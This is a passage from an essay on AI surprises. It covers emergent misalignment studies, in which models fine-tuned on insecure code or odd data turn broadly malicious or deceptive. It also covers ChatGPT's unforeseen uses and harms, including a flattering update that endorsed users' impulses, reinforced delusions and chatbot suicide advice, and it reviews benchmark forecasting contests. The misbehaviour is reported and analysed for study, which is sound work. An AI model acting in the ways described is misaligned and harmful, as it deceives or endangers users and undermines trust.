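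This doesn't yet explain why the model becomes malicious about dinner guests as well as code. Evans's answer is that a generally bad character is more plausible, given everything the model has read, than one who is kind and honest about everything except Python. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, makes the argument clearer. Let *M* be a character who is malicious in general, *C* one who is malicious only about code, and *D* the training data. Then

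P(*M* | *D*) / P(*C* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *M*) / P(*D* | *C*)] × [P(*M*) / P(*C*)].

Both characters would write the insecure code, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1. The outcome depends on the second ratio, which is large if pre-training text contains many general villains and hardly any who do harm only through code. The argument also fits the security-class data, since a helpful assistant would write insecure code for a student who asked for it. Training on that data therefore doesn't favor a different character.

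Taken literally, the formula predicts a nearly complete switch to *M*, which did not happen in GPT-4o. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the paper, Evans (2025) offered an account of training in which each step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Because all the examples show bad behaviour, nothing in the data trains it to stay good elsewhere. But once the model writes insecure code nearly every time, further training changes little. This account fits the finding that training on the same data several times did not increase misalignment. It also fits the higher rates of misalignment on questions that resemble the training data, where the old helpful character has less influence.

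Later studies found some direct evidence that the models were adopting characters. In one by OpenAI, a model with visible reasoning wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". According to Betley, the same researchers found patterns of internal activity that could increase or reduce the misalignment. They labelled the strongest "toxic persona". Several others involved sarcasm and satirical bad advice, which may be why so many of the answers sound like a cartoon villain.

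Emergent misalignment does not require safety training. Other people had suspected that it was a by-product of that training, in which developers teach a model a set of prohibitions, and that fine-tuning the model to break one reverses the rest. Betley and colleagues tested this on a base model, which has had pre-training but no post-training. When the prompt presented the model as an assistant, it gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code and 2.6% after secure code. When the prompt presented it as another user, the rates were 5.6% and 1.6%, which suggests that the fine-tuning mainly changed the assistant character. The 58.2% is not comparable with GPT-4o's 20%, because base models needed questions in a coding format, which raises the rate, but the difference between insecure and secure code remains.

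### Whether the effect counts as emergent

One of Nature's referees called the word "emergent" hype and asked for a plainer name, such as "narrow-to-wide misalignment". Betley first replied that other papers already used the term, but this did not persuade the referee.

The supplement to the Nature paper gives a better argument, using Wei, Tay and colleagues' definition of emergence, under which smaller models must show no sign of the ability. Training on insecure code had very little effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini but a strong one on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A possible reason, according to the supplement, is that a model can work out that an undisclosed flaw is malicious only if it notices the flaw and understands that the user doesn't know about it, which would be remarkable in a weak model. The supplement also states that, to the authors' knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour.

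The size argument is fairly good for insecure code but weaker for emergent misalignment as a whole. Follow-up work induced the effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and the rate generally rose with size. Researchers could extrapolate an effect that small models show to a lesser degree. The supplement's last point doesn't establish emergence in this sense either. People may fail to predict an effect because small models don't show it, or because nobody has tested small models for it. Before 2025 there was no curve to extrapolate, since no one had fine-tuned a series of models on insecure code and tested them on unrelated questions.

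### Challenges to the size and nature of the effect

By 2026 many teams had reproduced emergent misalignment, and criticism turned to how researchers measured it and what they inferred from it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same set of answers with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules. The share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore come entirely from the scoring.

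They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on odd but harmless data. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in things like music, and 4.52% after training on toilet-themed answers. These figures are close to GPT-4o's 6% after training on insecure code. Gupta and colleagues conclude that studies should subtract a baseline like this before attributing misalignment to malicious data. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and small models respond less to insecure code. Evans also suggests that recommending the worst possible film may be the closest a model can come to malice when answering a question about films. If so, the data on unpopular tastes are a mild form of malicious data and not a neutral baseline.

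Even ordinary data can appear to cause the effect. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model fine-tuned on several harmless, real-life datasets was rated misaligned under the usual scoring. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the scoring had counted several kinds of response as misaligned that don't fit the definition.

Superficial features of the data can also make misalignment look easier to cure than it is, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure it, and the second round of risky advice did not bring the misalignment back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths,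 the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The difference in length therefore explained the apparent quick and lasting cure, while the original misalignment was real.

A single rate can also hide what kind of misalignment a model has. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility to humans. They tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, with 3,202 items, excluding any item on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate often had very different profiles, so one percentage could describe both a model that mostly lies and one that mostly gives dangerous instructions. The study also supports the original finding, because models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase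 in misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious criticism in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation and that one can predict where it will appear. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity forms a long list of numbers. Before any harmful training, Li and colleagues averaged these lists over the training prompts. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average, as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. After training, prompts closer to the average tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. In the models without harmful training it was only −0.07.

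The method works somewhat less well for a single prompt than the correlation of −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. Still, the pattern held across many layers. They also found that putting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced the effect by an average of 52.5%.

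Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea of an evil character. When they instead told four models to be evil in the prompt, harmfulness had almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning). But the correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for one of the four models the two methods gave nearly the same correlation. The results count against a complete change of character that applies equally everywhere. They are compatible with Evans's weaker version, in which the helpful character survives and the bad one appears more often near the training data.

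### Could anyone have predicted it?

Explaining a result after seeing it is easy, because the explanation only has to fit what people already know. A fairer test is to ask what someone who believed the explanation beforehand would have predicted.

One explanation clearly fails this test. In the first round of review, the referee who disliked the name had called the observation original and asked for a convincing explanation of it. The referee later argued that the result was unsurprising, because a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. Narrow training could disrupt that direction and so weaken safety everywhere. But a model changed in this way would stop refusing harmful requests, and the insecure-code model still refused most of them.

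Vague expectations were more accurate, but they deserve less credit. One commentator had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. This was correct, but it would have fit thousands of other outcomes, and he wrote that the result still surprised him. Another had expected a general loss of ability and perhaps some unrequested hacking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, wrote that he would not have predicted the outcome. He quickly suggested an explanation, which was that models link good things together, so that secure code and decent behaviour are kept or lost together.

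Once the first result was public, people predicted its extensions fairly well. *On Emergent Misalignment* recorded an 85% forecast, from a conversation with Anthropic's model Claude 3.7, that a base model would also show the effect. It also quoted a commentator who expected stronger models to show it more. Both predictions held for the models in the first follow-ups. Two correct predictions prove little about forecasting skill, but they suggest that much of the difficulty was in thinking of the question.

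The idea of a changed character also helped researchers find a new effect that they were looking for. Evans's team asked whether a model could become misaligned from data that contained no bad behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that together fit Hitler's biography, such as his favourite music, and it identified as Hitler and expressed his political views. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team had adjusted the set-up somewhat to make it work, so they had not fully predicted the result.

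The team fine-tuned a model to answer with bird names that were common in the nineteenth century but have since fallen out of use. The model began to write as if it were living then, named the electric telegraph as a recent invention, and expressed outdated views about women. The team's earlier work had not led them to expect this, and they found it by accident too. Evans said they still don't know why it happens in some models and not in others.

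Li and colleagues' distances are more useful for forecasting than a verbal explanation because they can be calculated before training. But they rank prompts by how harmful the answers will be if training makes the model harmful. A researcher in 2024 who had not considered that possibility would have had no reason to score the answers for harm, and so would have had nothing to compare the distances with.

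*Training model to predict its own generalization* tries a more general approach, training models to answer questions about what would happen if they were trained on given examples. The method beat simpler ones at predicting emergent misalignment, which the method's developers now class among the less surprising cases. They had not yet validated it on cases that are hard to predict, partly because they lacked enough of them that small models could reproduce.

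## Uses and harms that followed ChatGPT's release

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. What people did with it was the main surprise for OpenAI, whereas emergent misalignment was a surprise about how a model behaves.

### What OpenAI expected

On the day of the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that language interfaces were going to be a big deal, but he described ChatGPT itself as an early demo with many limitations (Willison, 2025). A year later, one unnamed employee said that some staff had bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000 (Willison, 2023). It had a million users within five days. The bets are the closest thing to a numerical forecast from before the launch.

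Others who worked on ChatGPT also recalled underestimating how popular it would be. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. One of them, John Schulman, had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but nothing like mainstream popularity. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled on a podcast by OpenAI (2025) that on the first day he thought the dashboard might be broken, and that on the third he still expected interest to die off. He told another podcast, BG2Pod, that OpenAI had planned to wind the demo down after a month.

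OpenAI's staff expected little of ChatGPT partly because they had already seen something better. The company had finished training GPT-4, its next model, in about August 2022. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that next to a new model, people at the company see only the flaws in the old one. OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use ChatGPT before its release. Brockman wanted the launch to give the company practice at running such a service, and expected the real success to come with GPT-4 in March 2023. By his account, success came about four months earlier than he expected. He gave this account in 2026, so hindsight may have shaped it, but in February 2023 he had already told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been "that enamored" of the chatbot.

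People had asked how popular ChatGPT would be and guessed too low, so these were wrong forecasts rather than unknown unknowns. A later expectation was too high. OpenAI aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was still just short in July 2026, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users as AI rivalry heats*. The company has since reported about 1.2 billion, according to Press.pl's *OpenAI*. The counting method can include someone with several accounts or devices more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes.

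### A model that developers already had

ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a descendant of GPT-3. Software developers could already use similar models through OpenAI's API, which lets a program send text to a model and get text back. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, told Heaven that the same basic models had been available this way for almost a year. Schulman added that those models and ChatGPT scored almost the same on standard benchmarks.

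OpenAI had trained the new version on conversations and offered it for free through an ordinary chat window. Users no longer had to know how to write a prompt that a model would continue usefully. They could ask a poorly worded question, read the answer, and ask again.

Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, and Leike admitted that the team didn't understand what was driving ChatGPT's popularity. A free chat window was not enough by itself. Meta had opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, to the American public in August 2022, and it never caught on in the same way. The quality of ChatGPT's answers must have mattered too, and Liam Fedus, one of its developers, told Heaven that the conversational training data had helped a lot. Benchmarks at the time did not measure whether a model was pleasant and easy to talk to. So the surprise was mostly about an effect, ChatGPT's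 popularity, though it included some improvement in the model that the usual tests missed.

OpenAI misjudged demand again in March 2025, when it added a much better image generator to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, its head of research, said on the company's podcast that the response surprised him. Turley recalled that about 5% of India's internet users tried the feature over one weekend, including types of people he would not have expected to use ChatGPT.

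### What people use ChatGPT for

The launch announcement from OpenAI did not promise any particular use. Its stated purpose was to get users' feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses, and one of its sample conversations began with a programmer whose code wasn't working. Programming has since become a small part of what people ask ChatGPT. These are shares of all messages, from Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, who went through OpenAI's published data:

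| Kind of message | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Any topic, if related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

A use can grow even as its share falls. In the first year of this period alone, work messages more than tripled and other messages grew eightfold, so even programming questions became more numerous. The figures leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's separate tool for programmers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that they probably understate business and technical use.

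The most detailed study is *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. It follows the service until July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults used it. A language model sorted the messages so that no person had to read them. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in 11%, for instance when they were reflecting or playing. About a tenth of all messages were requests for teaching or tutoring.

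OpenAI had not designed ChatGPT as a tutor or a health adviser. The 2021 Stanford report by Bommasani and colleagues had chapters on education, healthcare and law, but it mostly discussed models that somebody would adapt for a field, and people used ChatGPT without that adaptation. In one case from 2023, an American mother typed notes from her son's MRI scan into ChatGPT after 17 doctors had failed to explain his three years of pain. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, a disorder of the spinal cord, and a neurosurgeon confirmed it. The press reported the case because it was remarkable, and there is no count of the parents who got a wrong answer.

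People also seem to find more uses over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts every task a person has ever tried and so can never fall. It also relies on a classifier with a list of 53 kinds of task. Such a classifier can measure how common a known use is, but it puts unlisted uses in the nearest category or under "other".

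### Attachment, from ELIZA onwards

In the 2025 study, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A widely read article based on posts in online forums had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, which implied a much larger share. Still, at about 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is nearly 50 million. The percentage is also a poor measure of attachment, since a lonely person may talk to ChatGPT every evening about football.

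Computer scientists had known since the 1960s that people can become attached to a program. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program he had written to imitate a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords and turned the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA could ask about the boyfriend without any understanding of what a boyfriend was. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that he had not realised that very short exposure to such a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

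Weizenbaum was warning about a reaction he had observed, and which had surprised him. Fifty years before ChatGPT's release, it was already known that even a simple program could cause it.

### How the early risk lists did

The most systematic list from before ChatGPT is *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, who published a revised version in 2022. It sets out 21 risks in six groups, from discrimination and leaks of private information to environmental costs. The Stanford report, also from 2021, discusses inequity, misuse, law, economics and the environment at length. Here is how the two compare with the harms that people have since reported:

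| Reported harm | In the 2021 and 2022 lists? |
|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide | Yes, with an example |
| Emotional reliance | In general terms, as too much trust in a human-like system |
| Reinforced delusions | In general terms, as false information that strengthens a belief |
| Flattery learned from users' approval | No, though other researchers had described it |
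| Distress when a company withdraws a model | No |

Weidinger and colleagues deserve full credit for anticipating the harm in the first row. They cited a 2020 test in which a mock patient asked a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 whether to commit suicide, and the chatbot said yes. They also warned that users might act on harmful advice from an assistant they trusted.

The 21 risks only partly covered emotional reliance. One was that people would treat a conversational system as human, trust it too much and use it unsafely. Another was that they would confide opinions and emotions that a company could exploit. Both are close to what happened, but they concern privacy and misplaced trust. Neither describes people who know they are talking to a program and still organise their days around it.

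It is harder to judge whether delusions were predicted. The DeepMind list included the risk that a model could make a person more confident of an unfounded opinion, with political polarisation as a consequence. A reader could stretch this to cover a man whom a chatbot encourages, over hundreds of hours, to believe that he has discovered a secret law of physics, but it's doubtful that anyone in 2021 would have read it that way. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard stated the worry clearly in a 2023 editorial, nine months after ChatGPT's release and well before the reports of 2025. He asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, and suggested that such a lifelike conversation with something one knows to be a machine might itself feed a delusion.

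Most harms will resemble at least one of the list's 21 broad entries, so a stricter test is whether an entry would have helped a developer decide what to check. In 2022 OpenAI's developers were checking for other problems. Schulman told Heaven that their biggest worry had been that the model made up facts. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said they had not thought of ChatGPT as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already in use. None of the four people interviewed mentioned attachment, although Leike said that the real safety problems are very hard to foresee before a system is in use.

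### The flattering update

OpenAI itself had listed emotional reliance as a concern by August 2024. Its safety report on GPT-4o, by then ChatGPT's main model, described testers who spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it. One told it, "This is our last day together". The company said it would study this further.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people. The model praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Chen explained on the podcast that OpenAI had trained the model to give answers that would earn more thumbs-up clicks from users. People like hearing good things about themselves, so a model that gets too much of its reward this way learns to say them. Chen said this "may be obvious in retrospect".

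Some people had foreseen the problem of sycophancy before OpenAI's update. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, described how training on human approval could produce "sycophants", models that please people in the short run regardless of the consequences. In 2022 Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic measured the tendency in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's political views back to them. A published test therefore existed before the update, but OpenAI wrote in its own account of the failure that its checks before release had not included a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the measured results and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and the company released it.

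OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. The model's tendency to agree with users and the use that made this tendency dangerous were therefore known separately. People who understood the tendency worried mostly about future systems that might deceive their makers, not about a chatbot that agrees with a person who has stopped taking medication.

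### Distress when a model is withdrawn

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some described losing a friend. OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back. Turley told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that he had not expected the backlash, which changed how OpenAI planned to retire models.

Five weeks earlier, on the podcast, Turley had called ChatGPT "very utilitarian", a tool for writing a dreaded email or analysing data in a spreadsheet. Someone who saw the product that way would expect people to welcome a better version. In the same conversation, he noted that young people increasingly used ChatGPT to think through relationships, and that this could sometimes do harm. But he apparently hadn't connected this to the company's routine replacement of models.

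There was a precedent in February 2023, when the makers of Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic role-play and users wrote about their changed companions as if mourning a death. OpenAI could easily have foreseen such a reaction by 2025, but if nobody there considered it when making the decision, that would still count as unawareness in Steele and Stefánsson's broad sense.

### How many people, and whether the chatbot is the cause

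In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, though the groups may overlap.

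OpenAI cautioned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method change the numbers a lot. If its automatic check wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would come to 0.05%, most of the 0.07%. The check could also miss people who express themselves indirectly.

Even exact figures would not show what the chatbot caused. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical, around 2.7 million of them would have it, not counting those with mania or other forms of psychosis. Half a million users could therefore show signs of psychosis or mania in a week even if ChatGPT had made no one worse, though it could also have made many of them worse.

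Those who think chatbots do cause harm cite the transcripts and a plausible mechanism. A friend eventually loses patience with a delusion, but a chatbot trained to be agreeable can keep elaborating it all night. Sceptics answer that people in distress look for someone to talk to, and that delusions have always borrowed from the technology of the day, including radio and television. One of the few experiments, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, not how much they used ChatGPT, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Comparing the same users' conversations before, during and after the update that made ChatGPT more flattering would be more informative, but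 only OpenAI has the data.

Courts are now hearing versions of this argument. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging on the basis of his chat history that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him hide his plans from them. OpenAI, relying on the same history, replied that ChatGPT had not caused his death, that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that it had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

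State governments sued other companies before they sued OpenAI. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over the chatbot in its Snapchat app. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI a year later. Eight more followed on 14 October 2026, all but one with Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. Turley said in 2025 that the company did not try to maximise the time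 people spent on ChatGPT, but did care whether they were still coming back after three months.

These are consumer-protection suits, which depend largely on whether OpenAI misled people about safety. A state could win one without establishing how many delusions ChatGPT has caused.

### Whether earlier inventions were as unpredictable

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that inventors and investors have regularly failed to see what major inventions were for, even after the inventions worked. In one of his examples, the patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, at first did not want to patent the laser because they saw no relevance to telephones. Lasers combined with glass fibre later transformed telephone communication. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at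 once, and the first to use optical fibre, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

Radio is another example. Guglielmo Marconi and his contemporaries expected people to use it to send messages from one sender to one receiver where they could not lay a telegraph wire, above all between ships and the shore. Broadcasting to the public, which became the main use, began in earnest only around 1920, some 25 years after Marconi's first experiments.

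Rosenberg's explanation is that people see a new technology as a better version of an old one, and that its later uses often depend on inventions that don't exist yet. The first point fits ChatGPT well. OpenAI's staff compared it with their other language models and saw an old model with a new interface. Turley's examples in 2025 were emails and spreadsheets.

His cases, though, like other collections of surprises, are not a fair sample. He chose inventions that became important, and inventions often become important because people find unexpected uses for them. The comparison is fairer for technologies that are general from the start, and a program that answers any question in ordinary language is about as general as a technology can be.

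The second half of the explanation fits ChatGPT less well. The laser had to wait for good optical fibre, and broadcasting for better transmitters and millions of home receivers. ChatGPT's users already had phones and could try a new use by typing a sentence. In under three years, companionship, home diagnosis and grief over a discontinued model went from rare or unheard of to things OpenAI had to plan for.

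## Forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2026

Surprises in benchmark scores are much easier to measure than surprises in how the public used ChatGPT, which few people had forecast in numbers. The organiser of a forecasting contest can name a test and a date, collect predictions, and look up the best score when the date arrives. Several groups have done this since 2021. Some also asked for a range around each prediction, which helps to tell a bad miss from an ordinary one.

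### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's group had helped create two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. The best model at the time could solve 6.9% of the competition math problems in MATH.

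| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, the 57-subject exam | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% prediction intervals. The forecasters had not expected scores on MATH to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly soon when he first saw the forecast. Progress on the altered pictures was slower than they expected.

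The timing made the miss look worse, because the 50.3% result was published on the day the forecasts fell due. The forecasters also had weak incentives, with an average prize of about $20 a question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026 without that limit, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by then.

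A likelier cause is that forecasters were extrapolating from models that answered without showing any working. GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced the early MATH results this way. Minerva, the Google model that reached 50.3%, wrote out its steps, attempted each problem many times and gave its most frequent answer. Wei and colleagues didn't publish their results on written steps until 2022, after the forecasts.

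### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related developments. Some were experts in a relevant field, such as AI or climate. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025.

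Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given the MATH result a probability of 9.3%, and experts had given it 21.4%. The probabilities were 7.2% and 25% for the MMLU result, and 20.1% and 43.5% for the result on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Averaged over these three questions and a fourth, about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the probabilities were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

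Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field and superforecasters had nearly the same accuracy. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, where superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, where superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both AI and climate were more optimistic about their field's technology than superforecasters were, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

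Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. According to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Simple rules could still fail on the AI questions. The no-change rule, for example, would have predicted no progress on the MATH benchmark.

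### The Metaculus tournament

An older set of forecasts is good evidence that people do not underestimate everything about AI. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of papers in various subfields, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

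The analysis checked for bias by looking at where each result fell within the distribution that users had forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, a result is equally likely to fall in any tenth of the distribution. The 69 results as a whole fit this pattern, but users had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

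Some of the overestimated quantities are weak evidence about language models. Several computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts were also not very good. About 30% scored no better than a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the whole range.

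### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most accurate forecasts of test scores came from people who already expected AI to advance very fast. Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict several scores for the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

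| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 (0.61 with o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

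In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The AI Digest updated the starting scores several weeks after opening the survey, so some respondents used the older scores.

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and stronger models that nobody had tested on it might have scored higher. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but the forecast missed the corrected score of 72.6% by nearly 13 points. Respondents forecast too high a score on the programming test, perhaps because they knew how hard developers were working on it.

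Forecasters were furthest off on hacking, where they underestimated the models. Of the few dozen people who explained their forecasts, some emphasised how hard the tasks were without extrapolating from earlier scores. Many others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, since these would attract scrutiny, but by 2026 OpenAI was advertising such results. Its *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for OpenAI's previous best model. The new model still failed more than half the time on a similar test, ExploitGym.

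### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that includes 339 experts. Most LEAP questions are about 2030 or later, but actual results have already exceeded some of the forecasts.

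The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes forecasts of the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute collected these forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. On 11 December, while the survey was still open, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which turned out to score 33%, the median forecast for 2030.

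The miss is less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Luck matters a lot with so few problems, and a model that solves five of 15 could plausibly have a success rate on similar problems anywhere from 12% to 62%.

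The panel also forecast scores on FrontierMath. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who joined the panel in August 2025, published his answers in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which he says was more optimistic than most. The score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's readers had predicted a higher score than Todd for a date a year earlier, and they made their forecast more than six months before he did. Lack of data can't explain the difference, because Todd had more recent information.

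### Points and odds

Part of Todd's explanation is that he had thought about scores on the wrong scale. The choice of scale matters for FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that typically take a researcher in the field several hours, and sometimes days. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the best score rose from 2% to about 40%. Someone who expected the same gain in points again would predict about 78%.

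One can also compare the odds, the number of problems solved for each one not solved. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 40% means odds of 2 to 3, which is about 33 times higher. Multiplying by 33 again gives odds of about 22 to 1, or 96%. This is the same as adding equal steps to the log-odds,

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

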